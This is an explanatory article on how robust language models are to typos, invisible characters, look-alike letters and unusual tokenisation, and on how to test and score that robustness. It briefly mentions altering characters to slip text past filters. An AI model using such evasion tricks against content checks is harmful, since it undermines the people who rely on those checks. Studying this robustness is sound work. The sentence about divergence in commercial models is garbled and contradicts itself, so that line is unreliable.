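# Semantic Robustness of Large Language Models to Altered Spelling, Characters and Tokenisation

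## How a language model receives text

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models, and the text people send them often contains typing errors, stray formatting characters from a web page, or letters that someone altered on purpose to get past a filter. Semantic robustness is the degree to which a model still gives the answer it would have given to the clean text.

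| Version | What arrives | What a person sees on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The young swan left the lake. | The young swan left the lake. |
| Misspelt | The youneg swan lfet the lkae. | The youneg swan lfet the lkae. |
| With invisible characters (each ◦ marks one) | The yo◦ung swan le◦ft the la◦ke. | The young swan left the lake. |
| Cut into other tokens (each / marks a cut inside a word) | The y/oung sw/an le/ft the la/ke. | The young swan left the lake. |

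A person can notice only the misspelling. The invisible characters take up no space on the screen, but copying the text copies them too. The last version has the same characters as the clean sentence and differs only in its tokens, the units of text in the model's vocabulary (often a word or part of a word).

Each of the three altered versions is a perturbation, a change to the input meant to preserve its meaning. A model has semantic invariance if it gives the same answer to inputs that differ in form but not in meaning. In practice, models have this property to varying degrees.

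A text file does not record how its text is split into tokens. A program called a tokeniser splits the text after it arrives, so a tester who wants a different split has to give the model the token numbers directly. Unusual splits also arise outside testing when developers prune or replace a model's vocabulary after training, as Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) point out in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*.

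### From characters to vectors

Computers store text as numbers. The Unicode standard assigns each character a number, its code point, usually written in hexadecimal. The Latin letter a is U+0061, and the Cyrillic letter а, which looks the same in most fonts, is U+0430. An encoding, nearly always UTF-8, then turns each code point into one to four bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. Latin a takes one byte, Cyrillic а takes two, and the zero-width space (U+200B), a common invisible character, takes three. The string "yo◦ung", where ◦ marks a zero-width space, therefore appears on screen as five letters but contains six characters and eight bytes.

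The tokeniser groups the text's bytes into tokens and replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary, which commonly has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The model uses that number only to look up a row in a table. The row is a vector, a list of often several thousand values learned in training. Every later computation works on such vectors, so the network never receives the letters themselves.

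### Byte-pair encoding, worked through

Most current models use a vocabulary built by byte-pair encoding, which began in 1994 as a method of data compression. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to split words. The procedure starts with single characters (or bytes, in most current models), counts all adjacent pairs in a body of text, and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. It repeats the counting and merging until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

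A toy corpus contains "you" nine times, "young" five times and the abbreviation "neg" three times. Alphabetical order breaks ties between pairs with equal counts. The starting vocabulary is the six letters y, o, u, n, g and e, and six merges follow.

| Merge | Pair and its count | New token | "young" after this merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | o + u, 14 | ou | y / ou / n / g |
| 2 | y + ou, 14 | you | you / n / g |
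| 3 | n + g, 5 | ng | you / ng |
| 4 | you + ng, 5 | young | young |
| 5 | e + g, 3 | eg | young |
| 6 | n + eg, 3 | neg | young |

The vocabulary now has twelve entries: six letters and six merges. To encode new text, the tokeniser splits it into characters and applies the merges in the same order. "Young" becomes one token. With the typo "youneg", merges 1 and 2 still produce "you", but merge 3 can't apply because an e separates the n from the g. Merge 4 depends on merge 3, so it can't apply either. Merges 5 and 6 then join the remaining letters, and the model receives two unrelated tokens, "you / neg", instead of the single token for "young". *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives this split as an example of how a typo changes a model's input.

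Typos usually raise fragmentation, the average number of tokens per word. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) replaced letters in English text with their neighbours on the keyboard, which raised fragmentation under GPT-3.5's tokeniser from 1.24 to 2.23. Deleting a letter also lengthened the token sequence, even though it shortened the text.

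### One string, many tokenisations

Because the merges run in a fixed order, a tokeniser always produces the same tokens for the same string. That sequence is the canonical tokenisation. The vocabulary permits others, since byte-pair encoding keeps its intermediate products: the toy vocabulary still contains "you" and "ng", and the sequence "you / ng" spells "young" exactly. Retokenisation means replacing the canonical sequence with another that spells exactly the same string. Ghosh and Jyothi write the whole set of possibilities for a string x as

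T(x) = { t : decode(t) = x },

where t is any sequence of vocabulary entries and decode joins its tokens back into text.

A string of n characters has n − 1 gaps between neighbours, and each gap can be cut or left uncut, so there are 2^(n−1) segmentations if every substring is in the vocabulary. The word "time" has three gaps and therefore eight segmentations: time, t/ime, ti/me, tim/e, t/i/me, t/im/e, ti/m/e and t/i/m/e. The last is the character-level tokenisation, in which every character is its own token. *Joint Optimization for Greedy Longest-match Tokenization* (2026) gives 16 segmentations for the five-letter "table" by the same formula.

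Real vocabularies lack most long substrings, so the formula gives an upper limit. To find the exact number, we count the ways to reach each position in the word, which is the sum of the counts at all earlier positions from which a single vocabulary entry leads to the current one. For "young" under the toy vocabulary, the counts after each letter are 1, 1, 3, 3 and 7, so the word has seven of a possible sixteen tokenisations. At least one tokenisation always exists because tokenisers keep all single bytes in the vocabulary. *Tokenisation via Convex Relaxations* (2026) states this guarantee formally.

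A longer text can be tokenised in an enormous number of ways. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted more than 10^267 tokenisations of the abstract of their paper, *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, under the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2. The number depends heavily on the vocabulary and the language. Ghosh and Jyothi found that Gujarati sentences have on average about 10^60 tokenisations with the tokeniser of Gemma-3-12B, but only about 10^1 with that of Qwen3-8B, which already cuts Gujarati nearly into single characters. Retokenising Gujarati for Qwen3-8B therefore changes the input very little, so a small drop in accuracy on such a test is weak evidence that the model is robust.

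### Inside the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of several dozen layers that share the same design. The network keeps one vector for each token position, and each layer updates that vector. The vector at a position after a given layer is called that position's hidden state.

Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward layer. Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes the weighted sum of vectors derived from their hidden states, and adds the result to the current position's hidden state. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. The feed-forward layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, multiplies by another matrix, and adds the result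 to the hidden state. Researchers call each output of the non-linear function a neuron. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and one of those tokens becomes the next token of the output.

Information flows only from earlier positions to later ones. When a word is split into "you / neg", the hidden state at "you" cannot reflect the "neg" that follows. The model can therefore recognise the word only at "neg" or later, where attention brings in information from "you". Detokenisation is the process by which a model combines a word's tokens into one representation of that word.

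Developers first train a base model, which learns only to continue text. They can then train it further on requests paired with good responses, producing an instruction-tuned model that answers requests. This second stage usually presents the request and response as separate turns of a conversation and scores the model only on its prediction of the response. A base model's training therefore favours continuing garbled text in the same garbled manner much more than an instruction-tuned model's training does.

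### Why collapse was the natural expectation

A token's number does not show how the token is spelled. If the toy vocabulary is numbered in order of creation, the letters y, o, u, n, g and e are 1 to 6, "you" is 8, "young" is 10 and "neg" is 12. The clean word "young" then reaches the model as 10, the typo "youneg" as 8, 12, and the character-level version as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The last two sequences share no number with the first, and the table of vectors does not record that entry 10 consists of entries 1 to 5. In *Tokenization Falling Short*, Chai, Fang and colleagues (2024) count this missing information about a token's internal structure among the defects they call the curse of tokenisation. A model can learn spelling only indirectly, from its training text.

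Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* that standard training uses only canonical tokenisations. The encoded toy corpus contains only the numbers 8, 10 and 12, so a model trained on it would get no practice with the other nine entries. In a real corpus, most of those pieces do appear inside other words, but hardly ever in a sequence that spells "young". Some developers, however, have trained models on randomly varied tokenisations.

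A misspelt word normally reaches a model in its canonical tokenisation, such as "You / neg" for the string "youneg". Since people mistype, web text contains many such words, so a model may well have met "lfet" in training, but it has had almost no chance to meet "left" split into "le / ft". *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that such splits reduce the performance of some instruction-tuned models in English much less than this lack of exposure would suggest. By that reasoning, a correctly spelt sentence with non-canonical tokenisation should be the hardest version for a model, and Ghosh and Jyothi write that one would generally expect performance to degrade on such input.

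Earlier results also supported this expectation. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) tested translation systems trained on clean text on noisy versions of transcribed TED talks. The output was scored in BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The German-to-English scores were as follows.

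| System and its input units | Clean | Two letters swapped | One wrong key | Letters fully scrambled | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nematus (byte-pair tokens) | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 10.68 |
| char2char (characters) | 29.97 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 0.28 | 12.68 |
| charCNN (words built from characters) | 34.79 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 1.02 | 14.02 |

The errors affected a large share of the words. The swap changed every word of four or more letters, though never its first or last letter, and the wrong key and the scrambling affected words throughout the text. The natural errors came from collections of mistakes made by Wikipedia editors and language learners. They replaced about 40% of the words in the German test set, so the last column reflects fewer altered words as well as a different kind of error. Even so, Nematus lost more than two thirds of its score there. A German speaker who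 did not know the scrambled-letters meme translated a scrambled sentence without trouble, though that is one person and one sentence. Natural errors lowered Google Translate's score on German from 38.7 to 18.6, and correcting the text first with Google's spell-checker raised it only to 25.0.

The tokeniser can't explain all of this brittleness, because char2char reads single characters instead of subword tokens and its performance also collapsed. Belinkov and Bisk attribute the brittleness to training on clean text. When they trained charCNN on a mixture of noise types, it became robust to several of them at once.

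Peters and Martins repeated the letter-swapping test with four newer systems, scoring them with COMET, a learned measure of translation quality. The systems scored between 88.24 and 89.64 on clean German-to-English text, but their estimated losses with a swap in every word varied widely. A conventional single-pair model from the OPUS-MT project would lose 65.8 points, the instruction-tuned TowerInstruct-7B 28.5, the multilingual translation model NLLB-3.3B 18.2, and GPT-3.5 4.4. These losses cannot be compared directly with the earlier BLEU losses because points on the two measures are not interchangeable.

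None of the open models in the comparison used a technique designed to produce this robustness. Size alone does not explain it either. M2M-1.2B and NLLB-1.3B are both multilingual and about the same size, but on English-to-French swaps M2M-1.2B did almost as badly as the OPUS model, while NLLB-1.3B did nearly as well as the 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB. Peters and Martins leave the cause open.

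## Designing a test: which changes to make and how to score them

A robustness test compares a model's answers to the same questions in clean and altered text. The comparison is fair only if the alteration leaves the correct answer unchanged, which not every alteration guarantees.

### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Examples | What a reader notices | Does the meaning survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
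| The visible string | "lfet" for "left", a neighbouring key, a missing letter | Wrong letters | Usually, but the edits need checking |
| The invisible string | A zero-width space inside a word, Cyrillic а for Latin a | Nothing, in most fonts | Yes, unless the exact characters matter, as in a password |
| Only the tokens | "le / ft" for "left" | Nothing | Always |
| The sentence structure | Reordered words or clauses, a paraphrase | Different wording | Often not: "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" |

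A look-alike letter counts as an invisible change because only its code point differs, even though the letter itself is in plain view.

Typos and invisible characters usually change the tokens as well, so the model has to process altered characters and an unfamiliar tokenisation at the same time.

Published robustness studies also include alterations that fit none of these rows. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares six alterations: random characters, keyboard typos, synonyms, shuffled tokens, random words and random tokens. Replacing a word with a random one normally changes what the sentence means, so a model that then responds differently has not failed a test of semantic invariance.

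### The condition for retokenisation

Ghosh and Jyothi treat the model as a function f that takes a token sequence and returns an output, which may be an answer, a set of probabilities or a hidden state. The model is invariant to tokenisation if

f(t1) ≈ f(t2) whenever decode(t1) = decode(t2).

Both sequences spell the same string, so testers don't need to check that the meaning is the same. They must still define "≈" by choosing a distance between outputs. The simplest is 0 if the two answers agree and 1 if they differ. Even a short text has too many tokenisations to test them all, so testers compare the canonical one with a random sample of the others.

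To sample every tokenisation of a word with equal probability, Zheng and colleagues build the word from left to right and weight each possible next token by the number of ways to finish the word after it. Under the toy vocabulary, "young" can start with "y" (four ways to finish), "you" (two ways) or "young" (one way), so the weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. After "you", the rest is either "ng" or "n / g", with equal chances. The tokenisation "you / ng" therefore has probability 2/7 × 1/2 = 1/7, as does each of the other six. Giving the three possible first tokens equal chances would instead leave "young" uncut a third of the time.

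Sampling uniformly from a word's possible tokenisations mostly produces splits into many short tokens, because there are more of these than splits into a few long ones. The seven tokenisations of "young" average 3.1 tokens, while the canonical version has one. Results for "random tokenisation" therefore usually come from heavily split text.

### Checking that an edit keeps the meaning

Character edits can change the meaning of a text, and with it the correct answer. Replacing one letter turns "The bridge is not safe" into "The bridge is now safe". Changing one digit turns a problem about 15 apples into a problem about 16. In code, renaming a variable in only one place usually breaks the program. For example, after `total = 5`, the line `print(totla)` produces an error. If the test is still scored against the original answer, a correct answer to the altered question is counted as a mistake.

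*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes MulTypo, a program that adds typing errors to text in 12 languages. It imitates four slips: hitting a neighbouring key, adding a letter, missing a letter, and swapping two adjacent letters that different hands type. It skips any word that contains a digit or a number word such as "three" or "hundred", because otherwise a lower score could simply reflect changed quantities. The researchers concede that this makes the errors slightly less realistic. They also kept typos out of the task instructions so that the task was always clear to the model.

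At least 15 people per language judged whether the errors looked natural. English readers accepted an average of 10.0 out of 15 sentences from MulTypo, compared with 4.8 from a program that ignored the keyboard layout. For Arabic, using the layout made no significant difference.

An edit that looks natural can still change the meaning, as when a slip to a neighbouring key turns "right" into "fight". To check for this, a tester can discard every edit that produces another dictionary word, then ask people who have not seen the originals to restore a sample of the remaining sentences.

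The choice of words to damage also affects how hard the test is. MulTypo picks words with a probability proportional to the square root of their length, so at the first draw a nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely to be picked as a four-letter word. Tsuji and colleagues put typos into the tokens that most influenced the model's prediction, so four typos in their design probably do more harm than four from MulTypo.

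Chan and colleagues compared random token replacements with deliberately selected ones in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They used negative log-likelihood as the score, which is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens of a text and rises as the model predicts the text less well. Clean text scored 3.92. Replacing up to 30% of the tokens with random ones raised the score to 8.52, and selecting the most damaging replacements at the same positions raised it to 11.03. These replacements change the meaning of the text, so the scores do not measure semantic robustness, but they suggest that a good score on random errors is weak evidence of how a model will handle errors selected by an attacker.

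### Why a damaged word is often recoverable

A reader can recover a damaged word only if the remaining letters and the surrounding text still identify it. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, examined how often this holds when English words keep their first and last letters in place but lose the order of the inner ones. "Typoglycemia" is a popular name for people's ability to read such text.

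Sorting the inner letters of a word alphabetically turns both "form" and "from" into "form", and both "except" and "expect" into "ecepxt". Of the 1,094,782 distinct words in the British National Corpus, only 1,372 (about 0.12%) coincide with another word in this way. Sorting all the letters, including the first and last, raises the number to 13,904 (1.27%).

These words make up a much larger share of running text, because some of them are very common. The 1,372 words occur 1,828 times each on average, or about 2.5 million times in total, in a corpus of roughly 100 million words. So about one word in forty is ambiguous when the order of its inner letters is lost.

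Most of these words can be told apart from context. Sperduti and Moreo blanked out the ambiguous word in 2,551,690 sentences and had BERT, a 2018 language model that fills gaps using the text on both sides, choose between the candidates. BERT chose the original word in 96.58% of the sentences. Its accuracy was 99.7% for "form" but only 39.1% for "spectre", where the other candidate was "sceptre". A likely reason is that "form" and "from" are usually different parts of speech, so grammar is often enough to identify the right word, whereas "spectre" and "sceptre" are both nouns.

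Because the rest of each sentence was clean, these percentages describe how much an intact context reveals. In a fully scrambled text, the context is damaged too. A chat model also reads from left to right, so when it reaches the damaged word it has seen only the words before it, whereas BERT used the words on both sides.

Readers can recover damaged words because a text contains more letters than they need to identify its words. Five letters can form 26^5 strings, about 11.9 million, and English uses perhaps ten thousand of them as words. A damaged word is therefore often close to only one real word, and context helps to decide the other cases. This redundancy is available to any reader, human or machine, but a particular model may not use it.

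A training experiment supports the idea that letter order is largely unnecessary. Sperduti and Moreo trained three small BERT models from scratch, one on clean Wikipedia text, one on text with each word's inner letters sorted, and one on text with all of each word's letters sorted. After 500,000 training steps, they averaged 0.712, 0.675 and 0.694 respectively on GLUE, a set of English language-understanding tasks. With four times as much training, the model trained on sorted inner letters reached 0.709, while the one trained on fully sorted words stayed at 0.694.

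These models learned a different but consistent spelling rather than how to unscramble words, because sorting always turns "embedding" into "ebddeimng". Random scrambling can produce a new string each time. Testers can also use sorting to find the ambiguous words in a question set before the test begins.

### Retention and the guessing rate

The most common score is retention, the accuracy on perturbed input divided by the accuracy on clean input. In the benchmark study by Zheng and colleagues, the instruction-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B solved 87.3% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with canonical tokens. With character-level tokenisation it solved 78.8%. Its retention is

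78.8 / 87.3 = 0.90, or 90%.

The same result can also be reported as a loss of 8.5 percentage points or a relative drop of 9.7%. Papers use all three forms, so readers have to convert them before comparing results.

GSM8K requires the model to write out a number, and a guess is almost never right. Multiple-choice tests are different. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with four options, the instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B fell from 77.0% to 32.4% in the same study. Its retention is 32.4 / 77.0, or 42%, but a model that ignored the questions and guessed would score about 25%. Subtracting the guessing rate g from both accuracies gives the share of the margin above guessing that remains:

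(perturbed − g) / (clean − g) = (32.4 − 25) / (77.0 − 25) = 7.4 / 52 = 0.14, or 14%.

OLMo-2-7B therefore lost most of its measurable ability on this test. Its retention of 42% does not make this obvious, because a model that guessed on every perturbed question would still have a retention of 32% (25 / 77).

The correction for guessing assumes that the model chooses one of the options. Some models respond to damaged text with gibberish or without choosing an option, which can push accuracy below the guessing rate and make the corrected score negative. Testers should count these responses separately, because failing to answer in the required format is a different problem from misreading the question.

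### Flip rate and McNemar's test

Accuracy can stay almost level while many individual answers change. For example, if a perturbation turns 40 correct answers wrong and 30 wrong answers correct in a test of 1,000 questions, accuracy falls by 1 percentage point. The flip rate, which is the share of answers that changed between right and wrong, is 7%.

McNemar's test estimates whether the fall in accuracy could be due to chance. It uses only the questions that flipped. With b questions lost and c gained, the statistic is

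(b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 30)² / (40 + 30) = 100 / 70 = 1.43.

If losses and gains were equally likely, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time. The value here, 1.43, is well below that, so there is no good evidence of a real fall in accuracy. With 44 lost and 26 gained, the flip rate would still be 7%, but the statistic would be 4.63 and the fall would count as significant. With 10 lost and none gained, accuracy would again fall by 1 point, but the flip rate would be only 1% and the statistic would be 10. The flip rate and the statistic measure different things, so a tester should report both.

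In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) proposed counting flips to compare a model before and after compression, such as storing its weights with fewer bits. Across seven benchmarks and six compression schemes, accuracy changed by at most about 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

Dutta and colleagues explain why so many wrong answers become right by looking at the margin between the probabilities of a model's best and second-best options. Wrong answers tend to have small margins, so a small disturbance changes them more easily. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, one form of 4-bit compression changed 5.0% of Llama2-70b chat's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. At those rates, in a set of 600 right and 400 wrong answers, 30 right answers would become wrong and about 53 wrong answers would change. If a third of those 53 changed to the correct option,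 about 18 would become right. The real share is typically above a third, because the remaining options are not equally likely.

Definitions of the flip rate vary. Dutta and colleagues leave out changes from one wrong answer to another; including them would have raised their count on MMLU by 43%. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) counts any change of answer as a flip. More accurate models tend to have lower flip rates. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a study of how models respond to reordered answer options, found a rank correlation of −0.88 between flip rate and accuracy among results with an accuracy of 75% or less. A low flip rate may therefore partly reflect a model's general ability.

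### Divergence between output distributions

A perturbation can change a model's probabilities without changing its answer. To measure this, a tester records the probability of each answer option for the clean prompt (P) and for the perturbed prompt (Q). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) log₂ [P(k) / Q(k)],

where the sum runs over the options k. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, has no upper limit, and depends on which distribution comes first. The Jensen–Shannon divergence removes the last two inconveniences by comparing both distributions with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

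JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

With base-2 logarithms, it always lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85 on a yes-or-no question. The answer is still "yes", but the KL divergence is 0.073 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.021. If the probability falls from 0.55 to 0.45 instead, the answer flips to "no", but the two divergences are only 0.029 and 0.007. An answer that flips can therefore have a smaller divergence than one that stays the same.

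Over many questions, KL divergence and flips usually rise together. Dutta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 between them on MMLU. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports that flips grow roughly with the square root of the divergence, so cutting the divergence to a quarter would only halve the flips. Both results come from compressed models, and the relation may differ for misspelt or retokenised input.

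Divergence has the advantage of using every question, including those whose answers did not change. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, the Jensen–Shannon divergence reliably detected moderate effects, while tests based on the flip rate hardly ever did. With only a hundred or so questions, the choice of measure can determine whether a real effect is detected.

Free-form answers have no fixed options to compare, so Chan and colleagues count the character or token edits needed to turn one output into the other and divide by the length of the longer output. This distance treats a reworded answer as a large change even if it means the same, so it overstates failures of semantic invariance. It can also conflict with negative log-likelihood. When the share of randomly replaced characters rose from 30% to 50%, the distance between GPT-2's outputs and the clean ones rose from 0.88 to 0.93, but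 its negative log-likelihood fell from 7.21 to 6.73, which on its own would suggest less damage.

### Similarity of hidden states

Hidden states can reveal whether the model represents the altered word as it represents the clean one. The usual measure for two vectors a and b is their cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The number needs a point of comparison, such as the similarity between unrelated words at the same layer. If unrelated words already score 0.8, a score of 0.85 for "young" and "youneg" means little.

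Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole sets of hidden states. The tester arranges the clean hidden states of one layer as the rows of a matrix A, does the same with the perturbed ones in B, and subtracts the average of each column. Then

CKA(A, B) = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ ‖BᵀB‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or uniformly rescaling all the vectors of one set does not affect it.

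CKA assumes that each row of A corresponds to the same row of B. A typo often breaks this correspondence. If "young" is one token and "youneg" is two, every later word moves down by one row. Chan and colleagues cut all inputs to 128 tokens, which gives the matrices the same size but does not line up the words. They warn that their CKA values for typos reflect both a real change in representation and this misalignment. Comparing only the hidden state at the last token of each word avoids the problem.

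### Controls

Tsuji and colleagues separated the effect of a typo's wrong letters from that of its extra tokens by pairing each misspelt input with a correctly spelt one split into the same number of tokens. For example, they paired the typo "a / you / neg / swan" with "a / y / oung / swan". They were looking for neurons that respond to typos as such, but the control works equally well for measuring accuracy. If a model scores 90% on clean text, 86% on the correctly spelt text with extra splits and 80% on the typos, about 4 points of the loss can be attributed to the extra splits and 6 to the wrong letters. This division is approximate because training text contains many typos but hardly any correctly spelt words split in unusual ways.

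Some answers change even when the input does not, because many systems choose their output tokens partly at random. Running the clean questions twice shows how often this happens. A flip rate of 7% would be unremarkable for a model that changes 6% of its answers between two identical runs. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* compared reordering the options with repeating the same prompt, and reordering changed clearly more answers for only one of the models, gpt-6-luna.

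Before blaming one kind of edit, a tester also needs to compare it with a harmless edit of the same size. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence of each question, it changed 14.1%, which is statistically indistinguishable. The sizes have to match because a larger harmless edit can change more answers. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the flip rate on one medical question rose from 6% to 14% as the share of paraphrased tokens rose from 5% to 60%. To show that look-alike letters are especially harmful, a tester therefore needs to compare them with another edit that affects as many tokens.

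Random perturbations also need several random seeds, the starting numbers that determine which edits a program makes, because one set of typos may hit the words that the answer depends on while another misses them. Ghosh and Jyothi sampled tokenisations with five seeds and reported the mean. The spread between seeds is worth reporting too, since a gap between two models that is smaller than this spread is weak evidence that they really differ.

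Testing a change at several strengths shows where performance starts to fall and how steeply. Zhao and colleagues set the number of typos to 10%, 40% and 70% of the number of words, and Tsuji and colleagues used 1 to 16 typos per input. For retokenisation, Zheng and colleagues used BPE-dropout, which skips each of the tokeniser's merges with a set probability, and varied that probability from 0.1 to 0.9. They then grouped the results by length ratio, the number of tokens divided by the number in the canonical tokenisation. The series should include a strength of zero, because the testing program has an error if that setting does not reproduce the score on unaltered text.

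Finally, the test should include some edits that ought to change the answer. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, and the answers flipped in 87% of cases for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 96% for the 70-billion one. Edits that a validity check rejects, such as replacing "not" with "now" or changing a digit, can also be used here. A model that keeps its old answer after such an edit may be recalling a familiar question instead of processing the edited one.

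### What access each test needs

| Test or score | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Typos, invisible characters and rearranged sentences, scored by retention or flip rate | Text in, text out |
| Divergence between output distributions | The probabilities of the next token |
| Retokenisation, and the split control for typos | Control of the token sequence that the model receives |
| Similarity of hidden states | The model's internal values, which usually means its weights |

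A tester cannot split "left" into the tokens "le" and "ft" by typing "le ft" into a text-only interface, because the space becomes part of the string. Ghosh and Jyothi had to extend a standard testing program so that it could pass chosen token sequences to open-weight models. They retokenised the whole question, including its instruction and answer options, but not the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or the special tokens that mark the parts of a conversation. A special token split into ordinary characters no longer works as a marker, and the model may misidentify where the question ends.

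Divergence cannbe calculated for some commercial models because they do not provide next-token probabilities. Yang and colleagues give Claude as an example. A commercial service may also delete invisible characters or correct the spelling before the text reaches the model, which can undermine even the simplest tests. The result then describes the service as a whole, and the model itself may be less robust than it appears.

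## Testing with typing errors, scrambled words and rearranged sentences

### How MulTypo imitates typing errors

For each error, MulTypo randomly selects the word to alter, the position of the error within it and the type of error. Zhao and colleagues, who presented the program at the ACL 2026 conference on computational linguistics, based these choices on earlier studies of typing. Each error halves the altered word's weight when the program next selects a word.

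The first letter is never chosen, because typists rarely get it wrong. The weights rise evenly from 0.1 for the second letter to 0.2 for the last. In a five-letter word the weights are 0, 0.1, 0.133, 0.167 and 0.2. These add up to 0.6, so the error falls on the last letter a third of the time and on the second letter a sixth of the time.

Replacements, deletions and swaps each make up 28.25% of the errors, and insertions make up the remaining 15.25%. A replacement uses the key directly to the left or right on the keyboard layout for the text's language, so an s can become an a or a d on an English keyboard and a q or a d on a French one. A swap can also exchange the last letter of a word with the space after it, which turns the German "der Teile" into "de rTeile".

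At a typo rate of 40%, slightly fewer than 40 words in 100 contain an error, since some receive two.

Zhao and colleagues tested nine open-weight models, each as a base model and in its instruction-tuned version: Gemma 3 with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters, Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion, and OLMo 2 with 1, 7 and 13 billion. The models had five tasks:

- XNLI: decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.
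- Belebele: answer a question about a passage by choosing one of four options.
- MMMLU: answer exam questions with four options.
- MGSM: solve school maths problems step by step and write out the result.
- FLORES-200: translate a sentence into or out of English.

Each prompt normally began with three worked examples. These contained typos at the same rate as the question, but their answers were correct.

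### Which tasks lose most

Accuracy fell as the typo rate rose, but more on some tasks than on others. Averaged over languages, the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models scored almost the same on XNLI, a natural-language inference benchmark, with 10% typos as without any. On MGSM, their accuracy fell from about 40% on clean text to about 27% with 70% typos. Zhao and colleagues conclude that typos harm reasoning and text generation more than natural-language inference.

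Guessing complicates this comparison because it gives the right answer a third of the time on XNLI but almost never on MGSM. The next table applies the correction for guessing to the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, which Zhao and colleagues tested in English, German, French and Hindi. It compares scores at 10% typos with scores at 70%, because they did not list scores without typos for this experiment.

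| Test | Score at 10% typos | Score at 70% typos | Share of score kept | Share kept above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 55.8 | 43.2 | 77% | 44% |
| Belebele | 76.6 | 61.9 | 81% | 71% |
| MMMLU | 43.4 | 31.3 | 72% | 34% |
| MGSM | 53.8 | 38.8 | 72% | 72% |

Maths loses more than inference in the raw scores, but inference loses far more once the scores are corrected for guessing. This result comes from only one model, and the order also depends on the kind of typo. When the errors ignored the keyboard layout, Gemma 3 4B fell from 46.9% to 12.0% on MGSM. It kept 26% of its score there, slightly less than the 32% of its above-chance score that it kept on XNLI. The raw scores are therefore weaker evidence than they appear that reasoning is the most fragile task.

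Some of the loss on MGSM may also come from truncated answers rather than misreading. Zhao and colleagues cut off each answer after 200 tokens, so a model that first restated a garbled question could run out of tokens before it reached the result.

The maths result extends to harder problems. Zhao and colleagues gave the Qwen3 models 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics contest, in five languages. For nearly all models and languages, accuracy fell as the typo rate rose. Each problem accounts for 1.7 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

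MulTypo's errors are generally milder than the two alternatives Zhao and colleagues tested: errors that don't depend on keyboard layout, and WikiTypos, a collection of real corrections from Wikipedia's edit history. Across five tasks and three typo rates, Gemma 3 4B scored highest with MulTypo in 12 of the 15 comparisons. On MGSM with 70% typos, it scored 38.8% with MulTypo and 16.4% with WikiTypos. Part of this gap arises because some Wikipedia edits replace a word with one of different meaning. Even so, a good score with MulTypo does not guarantee one with typos from another source.

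### Differences between languages

The next table gives the change in average score when Zhao and colleagues added 10% typos, as a percentage of the clean score.

| Language | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +2.0% | −5.6% | −3.0% |
| French | −2.8% | −3.3% | −6.3% |
| German | −1.5% | −4.0% | −6.4% |
| Greek | +0.2% | −6.5% | −5.1% |
| Russian | −11.9% | −4.7% | −15.8% |
| Arabic | −9.7% | −5.5% | −6.9% |
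| Hindi | −9.4% | −10.0% | −8.6% |
| Bengali | −10.6% | −17.5% | −5.9% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are more robust in languages that have plenty of training text and use the Latin alphabet. The Gemma column fits this well, apart from Greek, but the other two columns fit less well. Qwen3 lost more in English than in French, German, Russian or Arabic. Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 both lost the most in Russian, even though it has plenty of training text.

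The averages also cover different tasks. Greek had no maths test, which probably makes it look more robust than it would on the full set, and Bengali had no inference test. OLMo 2 averaged only 20.3 on clean Bengali text, so its score had little room to fall.

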